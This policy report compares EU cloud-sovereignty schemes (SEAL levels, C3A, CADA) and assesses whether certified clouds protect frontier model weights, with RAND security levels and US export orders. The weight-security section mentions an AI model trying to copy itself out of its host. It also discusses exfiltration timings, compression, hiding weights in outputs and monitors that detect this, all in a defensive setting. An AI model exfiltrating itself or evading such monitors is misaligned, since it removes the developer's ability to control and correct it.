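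The Commission issued its call on 10 October 2025, according to BISI's *From Vision to Practice*, and awarded the €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026. SEAL-2 was the minimum, so all four must have reached at least that level.

SEAL-2 allows for American technology. On the strategic objective, the European Commission describes a SEAL-2 provider as autonomous in its organisation but not in its technical choices. If the provider lost access to the underlying technology, its service would continue, but without updates and security patches. S3NS is in a similar position because it can run Google's software without Google for a time but depends on Google for updates.

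SEAL-3 is much harder to reach than SEAL-2. On the legal objective, a SEAL-2 provider only has to isolate itself by creating separate legal entities. A SEAL-3 provider must guarantee that non-EU law doesn't apply to it and that the service can continue. Most of its services must come from EU designers, and its core services must consist mostly of open-source software whose contributors are mostly European.

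The Commission assessed the offers using guidance with 43 questions, although the article that introduced the guidance mentions 48 criteria. Nine questions concern only the companies, and 19 apply separately to each technical layer, such as computing, storage and networks. Evaluators are supposed to check the whole chain of subproviders and suppliers. If they do this well, a bidder can't hide an American database behind a European company name.

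That work was considerable, because the bidders assessed themselves and the Commission had to check what they declared. The Commission wants more standardised questions and evidence next time. A small town using the framework would have to do the same checking with far fewer people.

The Commission also concluded that SEAL-4 isn't relevant today because the EU depends on others for chips and other hardware. It suggested relaxing the level, at least temporarily, so that SEAL-4 better distinguishes between providers, especially by how vulnerable they are to hostile takeovers. This would make the level more useful in a tender, but a provider that can't replace its processors isn't fully sovereign, so the Commission would have to drop the label "full digital sovereignty".

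### C3A adds sovereignty to C5

The BSI published its Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A) on 27 April 2026. According to arc42's *C3A*, a summary on a software architecture website, the BSI took the structure from the Commission's framework and turned its general factors into criteria that an auditor can check. C3A covers six domains, numbered SOV-1 to SOV-6: strategic, legal, data, operational, supply chain and technology sovereignty. The BSI omitted security because C5 and other BSI publications cover it, and environmental sustainability because that isn't the BSI's job.

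A provider must meet C5:2026 before C3A applies. Providers don't have to switch to that edition until June 2027, so audited evidence under C3A will probably be scarce until then. KPMG reports that the BSI plans to base the C3A audit on the C5 procedure. If it does, the evidence will be an auditor's report, as under C5, and not a decision by the state.

As in C5, there are basic and additional criteria, but C3A has no minimum set that every provider must meet. Customers choose what they need, sometimes from several versions of the same criterion. The main requirements include:

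- **Ownership (SOV-1).** The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and EU companies must effectively control it, according to the security company Link11.
- **Location (SOV-3-01).** Customers must be able to check where the provider stores and processes data, and can choose a version that limits this to the EU or to Germany. The criterion distinguishes customer data, account data, derived data and the provider's own data.
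- **Keys (SOV-3-02).** The provider must support encryption keys that customers manage outside its service, or an equivalent. The basic criterion covers infrastructure and platforms, and the additional one extends it to finished software.
- **Staff (SOV-4-01).** Everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's systems must be an EU citizen who lives in the EU. In the stricter version, they must live in Germany.
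- **Disconnection (SOV-4-09).** The service must keep working, without loss of security, when the provider cuts its network connections to non-EU systems. Customers stay connected.

The provider must have a written procedure for disconnection and test it at least once a year, according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. Under the additional criterion, it must also show its records to the responsible security authorities on request. These requirements are more concrete than SecNumCloud's operating autonomy, which doesn't require such a test. But a successful test of a few days wouldn't show how secure the service would be after a year without updates. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice president, said that for years to come, nobody will be able to operate offers such as AWS's European Sovereign Cloud completely decoupled.

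C3A also has a criterion for war, which requires a provider to be able to hand over operations to the federal authorities, along with the materials and staff they need, if Germany has to defend itself.

The catalogue isn't binding, but lawmakers and public buyers can make it so. Caspers expects it could become the benchmark for the federal administration, whose authorities already have to follow the BSI's minimum standard on external clouds. With C3A, an authority could ask for evidence of a successful disconnection instead of relying only on a provider's assurance about foreign law.

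### Is C3A too lenient?

CISPE, the European cloud association, thinks C3A legitimises the use of American hyperscalers. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, it objects that the rule on European control covers only the main provider, while a subprovider only needs to have its registered main branch in Germany or the EU. Bonn-based CenterDevice might therefore meet the ownership criterion even though it runs on American-owned AWS and stores its customers' documents there. CISPE also complains that providers only have to analyse the risk of foreign access once a year and don't have to remove the risks they find.

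Customers can close only part of this serious gap themselves. A CenterDevice customer could demand that the service meet the additional criterion on keys. This would protect stored documents from an American court, but not documents that the software has decrypted for use.

Two of CISPE's other complaints are weaker. It says C3A doesn't protect customers who want to change provider, but the BSI deals with portability in C5:2026, which every C3A provider has to meet. It also says metadata and account information remain completely unprotected. That may be true of the annual risk analysis, but the location criterion explicitly covers account data and derived data.

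CISPE also finds C3A too strict about source code. Providers must keep a daily copy of their source code in the EU, along with the tools to build the software, so that they can repair it in an emergency. CISPE argues that no medium-sized company can force a global software firm to hand over its code, whereas Delos, a German cloud that SAP runs with Microsoft's technology, could meet the requirement. If so, C3A would favour large companies with American partners over small European ones with a few bought components. A small provider can avoid the problem by using open-source software, but it may have to rebuild part of its service.

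Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's technology strategy department, replied that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that C3A is meant to make dependencies controllable. She also defended showing the draft to American companies in advance, saying that if they had said they could meet it, the BSI would have known it wasn't strict enough. This is a reasonable test if the companies didn't understate what they could do.

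### CADA's four levels

The Commission proposed CADA on 3 June 2026. The Act calls its grades "Union assurance levels", but they measure sovereignty and are separate from the "basic", "substantial" and "high" assurance levels of the Cybersecurity Act. The main criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
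|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's seat, systems and data | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Staff | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer needs them | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Non-EU owner with control | Yes, with one exception | Yes, if the provider prevents foreign access and disruption | Only from countries the Commission has recognised | No |
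| Non-EU software | No special rule | Yes, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Yes, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Only if no non-EU company effectively controls its development |
| Security | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

A public body can explicitly allow some data to leave the EU, but not sensitive data at level 4. The level 1 exception on owners concerns companies from countries that require providers by law to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This seems aimed at China. The levels build on each other, so a service that fails a criterion at level 2 can't reach level 3.

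From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train an AI system that a non-EU company operates. Providers with subsidiaries abroad must also separate them legally, technically and organisationally from the EU parent. For example, OVHcloud's American subsidiary could not have access to the systems that hold EU customers' data or authority to instruct the staff who run them.

The Act defines control much as ENISA's May 2023 draft did, by influence over a company's decisions, whereas SecNumCloud uses percentage caps. Auditors have to trace every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes and look for vetoes, loans and long supply contracts that could have the same effect as ownership. This should catch arrangements that SecNumCloud's caps miss, but two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

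#### Can an American-owned service reach level 2?

A provider under American control can reach level 2 only if it has measures that prevent its parent company or the US government from accessing customer data, disrupting the service or making the provider enforce American sanctions. The evidence an auditor should request includes proof that the provider is "legally, technically and operationally" unable to comply with a foreign request for data.

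The technical part is feasible if customers hold the keys and nobody at the parent company can reach the systems. The legal part is harder if, as the Cologne scholars concluded, an American court can order the parent to use its power over the subsidiary. The Commission writes in the recitals of its proposal for the Act that the special versions cloud providers have launched for European customers don't address the core sovereignty issues.

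The list of evidence is only indicative, however, so an auditor could accept strong technical barriers. Level 2 is the minimum for public activities that matter to public order. If auditors apply the legal part strictly, American-owned providers will lose that whole market, even though the Act formally excludes them only from level 3.

American providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States as an associated country. An associated country must protect data adequately, which the Commission has already found that the United States does. It must also have no means of forcing a provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law doesn't support. The American sanctions against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor suggest that the United States wouldn't meet this second condition. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan,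 Switzerland and the United Kingdom before making the proposal, and their providers may have a better chance.

### Who checks, and who has to buy?

For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. A national authority then reviews the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized enterprise. In that case, the statement counts automatically in every member state. Such a provider could therefore enter the public market before anyone has checked its claims, though the authorities can still fine it if the claims are false.

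For levels 2 to 4, the provider hires and pays an independent auditor, as in C5, but here a public authority then decides whether to recognise the service. The authority in the provider's home country has 60 days to examine the audit report and evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If they can't agree, the Commission can make a binding decision. Recognition is valid throughout the EU, and an auditor reviews it every year.

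CADA also has stricter rules on auditors' independence. An auditor can't have sold the provider related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, or audited it under the Act in the previous ten years, although the same firm may do the annual reviews. Customers can seek compensation for damage caused by the provider breaking its obligations.

Every public body would have to use at least a level 1 service. For activities that help preserve public order, such as defence, justice, policing and public services in the sectors that NIS2 covers, it would need level 2, 3 or 4. Each member state would carry out a risk assessment every two years to decide which level fits each activity. If the Commission thought a level was inappropriate, it could specify another one.

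If the Frankfurt hospital is public and Germany requires level 3 for patient records, the hospital would have up to 12 months to leave its American-owned provider. If Germany chose level 2 instead, the provider would have to convince an auditor that it can keep its parent company out. A private hospital could do a similar assessment voluntarily, but under the Act the Commission could later require private organisations in highly critical sectors to carry out assessments and take protective measures.

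Buyers can make exceptions if no recognised service meets their needs, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable offers, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The cost exception could become important. Few providers have a SecNumCloud qualification, and level 3 services may be just as scarce at first, so many buyers will be able to cite high prices.

Public bodies that buy innovative cloud or AI services would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to the European cloud industry. These criteria must not decide the contract, so they will probably have little effect. The compulsory levels are stronger, and the Commission defends them under the public order exception in the WTO's procurement agreement. That defence is easier to make for police databases than for the level 1 rule, which applies even to a town's canteen menus. But level 1 does let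 American-owned providers take part.

### What happens to EUCS and national schemes?

CADA would give EUCS a new purpose, because levels 2 and 3 require a "substantial" certificate under an EU cloud scheme and level 4 requires a "high" one. Until the EU has such a scheme, national schemes take its place. If there is no national scheme either, the provider must show that it meets the highest standards under EU law. The EU could therefore start using CADA before finishing EUCS.

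SecNumCloud fits the national route well because ANSSI, a state agency, issues the qualification. C5's fit is less certain. The proposal refers to certification schemes and lists certificates from national authorities as evidence, but a C5 report comes from a private auditor. The list isn't exhaustive, so auditors could accept C5, but Germany would do well to have this clarified before its providers rely on C5.

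The Commission chose a regulation for CADA because it wants to harmonise the rules fully and thinks national approaches fragment the market. France probably couldn't keep SecNumCloud's ownership caps as an extra condition for ordinary public contracts under such a regulation, but it might be able to keep them where national security is at stake. A provider with 30% American ownership but no American control would then fail SecNumCloud but could still qualify for CADA's highest levels.

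The other half of this plan is the Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, which sets separate rules for high-risk suppliers. Banning a supplier under those rules could force a private power company to remove that supplier's equipment, while a low CADA level would only keep a service out of certain public contracts.

The drawback of separating these subjects is that a cloud provider may need a security certificate, a sovereignty audit and a check of its suppliers, each under different rules.

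### Where CADA stands and who objects

CADA still needs the approval of Parliament and the Council, so any of its levels and criteria could change. The European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Unlike the EUCS drafts, the proposal came with an impact assessment, which the Commission's internal review board accepted in May 2026 while asking for improvements. The Act wouldn't affect public buyers quickly, because member states would have a year after its entry into force to do their first risk assessments. If it entered into force in January 2028, some ministries could stay with their current providers until early 2030.

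European industry mostly likes the idea of common criteria but disagrees about the details. Connect Europe, the telecoms association, wants changes on six subjects, including the sovereignty levels, overlap with other EU laws and possible indirect effects on private companies. CISPE (2026) has created its own labels. Its "sovereign" badge covers ownership, control and jurisdiction, while a separate "resilient" badge is for services with some non-sovereign elements. CISPE calls the two routes "equally legitimate". This position is more relaxed than its criticism of C3A, although the separate badges let customers see the difference.

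The law firm CMS argues against ownership tests, calling them blunt because European companies also depend on foreign chips and software and can fall under foreign laws themselves. Its best example is OVHcloud. A Canadian court ordered the company's Canadian subsidiary to produce account data, although the subsidiary argued that the data was outside Canada and inaccessible to it. French ownership therefore doesn't rule out data demands from courts outside Europe.

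CMS would keep ownership as one factor among several and give more weight to encryption, access controls, support arrangements and plans for changing provider. It notes that the American, British, Australian and Singaporean schemes don't exclude providers because of their nationality, and warns that the cost of separate European infrastructure could act as a hidden tariff.

The Canadian case is a good argument for CADA's rule on foreign subsidiaries, but a weaker one against ownership tests, because a subsidiary without access to the systems can't hand over much, whereas a parent can order its subsidiary to act. CADA's level 2 already resembles what CMS proposes, since foreign-owned providers can meet it, depending on what they have done to keep their owners away from the data. The main disagreement is about level 3 and above, where even excellent safeguards can't make up for an American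 parent. That seems justified for a ministry of defence, but whether it is justified for a public hospital depends on how strictly auditors apply level 2.

### Three services compared

The following grades are for three hypothetical services. All of them keep their data and staff in the EU, employ EU citizens and have the necessary security certificates.

- The *American-owned subsidiary* has its own management and lets customers hold their keys, but runs its parent's software.
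- The *European operator* has European owners and runs licensed American software. It can inspect the source code, and the vendor has no access to customer data.
- The *European provider* has European owners and develops its own software, but buys chips from American companies.

A question mark means that the texts leave the grade uncertain.

| Service | Cloud Sovereignty Framework | C3A | CADA |
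|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned subsidiary | SEAL-1 or SEAL-2 (?) | Fails on ownership; can pass on location, staff and keys; disconnection (?) | Level 1; perhaps level 2 (?) |
| European operator of American software | SEAL-2 | Passes on ownership; disconnection and source code depend on the licence (?) | Probably level 3 (?) |
| European provider with its own software | SEAL-2 or SEAL-3 (?) | Passes on ownership and probably on disconnection; source code of bought components (?) | Level 3; perhaps level 4 (?) |

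The American-owned subsidiary's SEAL depends on whether its parent's control counts as exclusive or indirect. Its separate management is an argument for SEAL-2, because the Commission's guidance accepts separate entities at that level. It fails C3A's ownership criterion, but a customer that cares only about keys and location could leave that criterion out.

The European operator can't get SEAL-3, since most of its software is neither European nor open source. CADA is less strict. Under its annexes, joint ventures between EU and non-EU companies can qualify, and level 3 allows foreign software if the operator has the code audited, blocks dangerous remote functions and tests a plan for switching to an alternative. This plan could be the hardest part for a company like S3NS, although the alternative needs only minimal functions if no equivalent exists. An auditor might also decide that a long-term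 licence the operator can't do without, combined with other ties, gives the American vendor control over the operator. The operator can't reach level 4 as long as the vendor decides how the software develops.

The European provider could miss the open-source requirement for SEAL-3 if its own software is closed source. The minimum rule would then limit it to SEAL-2, the same level as the operator and perhaps the American-owned subsidiary. In a tender that requires at least SEAL-2, only the score would separate them. CADA would probably place the provider at least two levels above a subsidiary that fails the test for level 2.

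The provider's American chips rule out SEAL-4 but don't affect its CADA level, because the Commission excluded hardware from the Act's criteria. The provider could reach CADA level 4 if no non-EU company effectively controls any of its software, including the databases and other components it buys. CADA's highest level would therefore offer a buyer worried about a ban on chip exports less reassurance than its name suggests.

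## Would a certified cloud protect frontier model weights from theft?

A C5 report or a SecNumCloud qualification is good evidence that a provider has the ordinary defences that keep most criminals away from model weights. It doesn't show that the provider could keep out a determined state, and it doesn't cover the AI developer's own staff. The security requirements matter most for preventing theft, because rules on who owns the provider do little to stop thieves.

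### What makes weights unusual to host

Most of the investment in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, ends up in its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

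The developer also can't supervise how a thief uses the model. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The developer can't recall or change stolen copies.

Weights have to be readable while the model runs, so encrypting the stored file does not protect the copies in use. Models run on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculations in AI. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If each accelerator can hold 200 gigabytes, a single running copy needs at least ten, and a popular service runs many copies.

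The file's size does help the defender, because a thief needs time to move it. The table shows how long copying this model takes at a steady speed. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which loses some quality.

| Outbound speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
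| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At ordinary data-centre transfer speeds, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone reads the alarm. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models how compression affects a thief's chances of success and considers three defences that change the model.

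Weights are still easier to protect than much of an AI developer's know-how. RAND points out that most people who use weights don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that makes copying difficult. Know-how is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

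### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the origin of the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. Each level describes the attackers a system should withstand, as summarised in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025):

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
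- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the best intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the very best of these institutions.

A system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to address. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop them, which is sensible because those attackers may know unpublished techniques.

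RAND based its work on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 national security officials. The experts sometimes disagreed significantly, and most commented on fewer than half of the possible types of attack, so the levels are informed judgements.

### What developers aim for

Some AI companies have committed to protecting model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

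Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is one of the more detailed commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list of attackers, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques. The list excludes states that design a new attack specifically for Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The paper criticises Anthropic for not setting a quantitative threshold for its security measures to meet.

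The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also leaves developers some choice over which attackers to defend against. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, non-state outside groups and any others they expect. The code's measures include a register of all stored copies of the weights, encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing where appropriate. A signatory that rents servers needs its host's help with several of these, and a C5 report could supply some of the evidence.

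The most ambitious requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit their companies to it.

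The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The weights stay inside this network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. This suits a company that uses its best models internally for research, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet couldn't run that service from such a network.

### What the two schemes cover

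The table grades C5:2026 and SecNumCloud 3.2 against the main needs. The C5:2026 grades are based on summaries by KolTEQ, KPMG and Digital Policy Alert, and on the 2020 edition's requirements. "Absent" means the scheme has no specific requirement.

| Need | C5:2026 | SecNumCloud 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for stored weights | Covered | Covered |
| Separation from other customers | Partly covered: customers may share hardware | Partly covered: customers may share hardware |
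| Weights in use hidden from the provider | Partly covered: confidential computing | Absent: contractual promises only |
| Control of the provider's administrators and remote maintenance | Partly covered | Covered |
| Physical access to the machines | Covered | Covered |
| Accelerator firmware | Partly covered: attestation and updates | Partly covered: inspection of updates |
| Links between accelerators | Absent | Partly covered: cables and network separation |
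| Detection of unusual outbound traffic | Partly covered | Covered |
| Limit on outbound volume | Absent | Absent |
| Insiders at the AI developer | Absent | Absent |

Both schemes protect best against the risks that all cloud customers share. Under SecNumCloud, production servers must be in "sensitive zones", which people can enter only with two proofs of identity, such as a badge and a fingerprint. These zones must have no direct entrance from a public area, and the provider must review the entry logs at least monthly. Administrators must use computers reserved for administration.

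A technician who hasn't passed the provider's background checks has to do remote maintenance of the infrastructure (12.13) through a secure gateway, under the same kind of live supervision as in customer support. This matters for accelerators because the provider may need the manufacturer's engineers to repair them.

The schemes are less reassuring on separation between customers. The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) OPS-24* paraphrases C5's 2020 criterion as requiring strict separation of data on shared virtual and physical resources, based on a risk analysis. ANSSI warns that virtualisation, the usual way to divide a machine between customers, isn't equivalent to physical separation. A developer with frontier weights should therefore rent whole machines, which neither scheme requires.

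### Can confidential computing protect weights in use?

Confidential computing is the most relevant addition in C5:2026 because it could let a developer run a model without exposing the weights to the host. KolTEQ reports that providers must update the hardware and software this protection depends on and carry out penetration tests when events require them.

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence but concludes that it can't protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted attack. Confidential computing alone also isn't enough to meet SecNumCloud's rules on foreign law. Processor makers explicitly exclude physical attacks and attacks through their own supply chain from what their products should withstand, and a state could attempt either.

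The protection is also hard to check. *Remote attestation* is a signed report from the processor that shows the customer which code is running in the sealed area. According to ANSSI, customers of confidential virtual machines in current clouds can't check every step from start-up to the finished application, because the provider supplies some of the early code and doesn't always let them inspect it. C5's strongest grade requires the customer to verify everything, so it may be hard to reach in practice.

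The developer also has to connect attestation to its encryption keys. If a key service outside the host's control releases the key only after a successful check, stolen storage disks are useless. But the model can't start if that service is down. Putting the developer's own key into the host's key service avoids this problem but means the developer has to trust the host again, as ANSSI points out.

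#### Accelerators and the links between them

The sealed area was originally a feature of the main processor, but AI models do most of their work on accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues found that accelerators vary in the protections they offer and still fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a sealed area in the main processor. The draft would have the accelerator control these itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the machine.

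Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is a related weakness. SecNumCloud requires the provider to check software updates for authenticity and harmful content before they enter its infrastructure. This helps against forged updates, but less so if a state has compromised the manufacturer, because the update would then carry a genuine signature.

The accelerators running a large model also exchange data constantly over high-speed links. SecNumCloud requires the provider to protect cables against interception and separate network traffic by customer, which it can do physically. The provider doesn't have to encrypt traffic between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want that traffic encrypted because an attacker inside the building could otherwise tap the links.

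Confidential computing still helps protect weights. It makes attacks by other customers harder and stops an administrator from simply reading the memory. ANSSI advises anyone who considers the host potentially hostile to move to a trusted provider or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. For frontier weights, either option is better than relying on the chip alone.

### Would anyone notice two terabytes leaving?

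SecNumCloud's section on monitoring outbound flows (12.14) covers what the infrastructure itself sends out, such as billing information and logs for analysing incidents. The provider must be able to inspect these and remove anything that could reveal customers' data. The section doesn't limit what a customer's own machines send, so it doesn't stop someone from copying weights out through them.

The provider must also have sensors at every connection between the service and outside networks, and deal with alarms at least daily. The sensors could detect a large transfer, but a daily check would be too late to stop one that takes 27 minutes. According to KolTEQ, C5:2026 requires providers to monitor containers for unexpected data flows. But many customers legitimately copy terabytes to a backup site, so the provider can't easily tell a theft from a backup. The developer knows what its own traffic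 should look like, so it can better set a limit on transfers.

A limit on outgoing data can be quite low for a model that answers in text. If 10,000 people use the model at once and each receives 50 tokens per second, at about five bytes per token, their answers total 20 megabits per second. At that limit, a thief would need over nine days to copy out the two-terabyte model, even using the whole connection, with no user receiving an answer. A compressed copy would still take more than two days, and the developer would probably notice.

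A thief might hide the weights in what look like normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a server's output to detect this. The check is meant to extend the time a secret theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a system move from SL3 to SL4.

The draft SL5 standard would go further by physically limiting the bandwidth of each weight enclave, which protects the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. A general cloud scheme couldn't impose such a limit on all customers, since a video service, for example, needs to send far more data than a chatbot. But the scheme could require providers to offer a limit that customers can't switch off without a second person's approval.

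### Insiders at the AI developer

A certified host can't stop someone who already has permission to copy the weights. In 2024, RAND reported at least one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral. A C5 report on the host wouldn't have prevented either leak. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

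The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's account because both models in these cases got out through people with legitimate access, not through a break-in at a data centre. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy would try to leave no trace.

The developer, like any other cloud customer, is responsible for controlling its own staff's access. The SL5 draft has five tiers of staff checks and requires two people for critical operations on the weights. Its contributors aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. To the host, an AI model that tries to copy itself out is customer software like any other. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that risk.

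### Does the BSI's AI catalogue help?

The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, or AIC4, extends C5 to cloud services that use machine learning. It covers subjects such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias throughout an AI service's life. Audits work much as they do under C5. The BSI recommends that customers obtain both reports, since AIC4 relies on C5 for ordinary IT security.

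AIC4 deals with weight theft only indirectly. Criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management, including attacks that extract data from a model. This mainly concerns memorised training data, though the criterion could reasonably include attempts to imitate a model by querying it many times. Copying the weights file isn't an AI-specific attack, so protection against it still depends on C5.

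The catalogue is also dated. The BSI wrote it with techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind, and it doesn't explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which is now important in training frontier models. The BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria continues.

An AI developer that sells its model as a cloud service is also a cloud provider, so it can have its own C5 and AIC4 audits. An auditor would then examine how the developer controls its staff's access, which the host's report doesn't cover. This would narrow the gap on insiders, but the controls would only be checked against C5's baseline.

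### Are there enough certified accelerators?

Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than serving a copy of it to users. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a year's work by one accelerator. Completing 5,000 GPU-years of training in three months requires 20,000 accelerators running together. Newer frontier models probably need far more. A single copy of the two-terabyte model could serve users from a few dozen accelerators, even with generous room for other data.

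Neither scheme measures capacity, and a provider could have its virtual machine service certified while leaving its accelerators out of scope. It is unclear whether any C5-attested or SecNumCloud-qualified service includes enough accelerators for frontier training. Serving a model is much more realistic, but a developer should check that the scope covers both the accelerators it wants and the building that houses them.

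If a developer trains a model elsewhere and then serves it from a qualified French cloud, copies of the weights exist in both places. A thief can target the less protected copy, so the qualification protects the French copy without necessarily making the model harder to steal.

### How far up RAND's scale do the certificates reach?

Nobody has published an official mapping between RAND's levels and the European schemes, but they can be roughly compared by the attackers each is meant to stop. C5:2026 is aligned with the draft EUCS's "substantial" level, which is meant for attackers with limited skills and resources. AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5)* describes the scheme as a way to demonstrate security against "common cyber-attacks", which is close to SL2.

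SecNumCloud goes further, with penetration tests, staff checks and supervised maintenance. A developer could reasonably use a qualified service as part of an SL3 system if it added its own controls on staff, keys and outbound traffic. Using one for SL4 is much less plausible, because ANSSI doesn't present SecNumCloud as sufficient for classified defence information, and foreign intelligence services may be just as interested in frontier weights.

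The BSI intends C5 only as a baseline, so this isn't a failure of the schemes. A host can also be much more secure than its certificate requires, and the hyperscalers have strong security teams and a strong incentive to protect their largest customers. But a developer that wants to know whether its host could stop a state from stealing its weights needs evidence from tests designed for that purpose.

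Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5, the top of the scale, to include most controls from existing high-security baselines, and they wrote their draft as an addition to an American government catalogue of controls. A developer could build on SecNumCloud in a similar way but would have to start early. The researchers warn that new security features in accelerators take years to develop, so a developer that waits until its model is worth a state's best efforts to steal will have to protect it with the chips already on the market.

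## Whose law reaches the weights when the host is certified?

A SecNumCloud qualification helps protect the cloud provider that hosts a model from foreign court orders, but it doesn't protect the AI developer that rents the provider's machines. If Anthropic ran its models on a qualified French cloud, an American court could still order Anthropic to produce the weights. The American government could also order the company to cut off European users, as it did in June 2026.

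Section 19.6 of SecNumCloud sets conditions for the provider and its suppliers, but not for the customer. That works for a European hospital that wants to protect its own files. An AI developer is also a customer, but it may be a foreign company whose users depend on it. A government can order a company to disclose the weights, to stop running the model, or not to send the weights abroad, and each order may go to a different company.

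### American export rules on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on civilian technology with military uses. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips and, for the first time, some model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule would have let developers store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions.

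The limits on chips depended on the country. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a top tier of 18 allies with almost no restrictions, a large middle tier with caps, and a bottom tier, including China and Russia, that could get no advanced chips. France and Germany were in the top tier, but Poland wasn't. One of the "red flags" in the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, is a cloud provider renting out computing power to help a company from certain countries train a covered model.

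Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not do so. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights from the export control list.

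But the American government can restrict a model without such an entry. Lawfare explains that BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

#### The Fable and Mythos order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government apparently knew of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said other public models could do the same.

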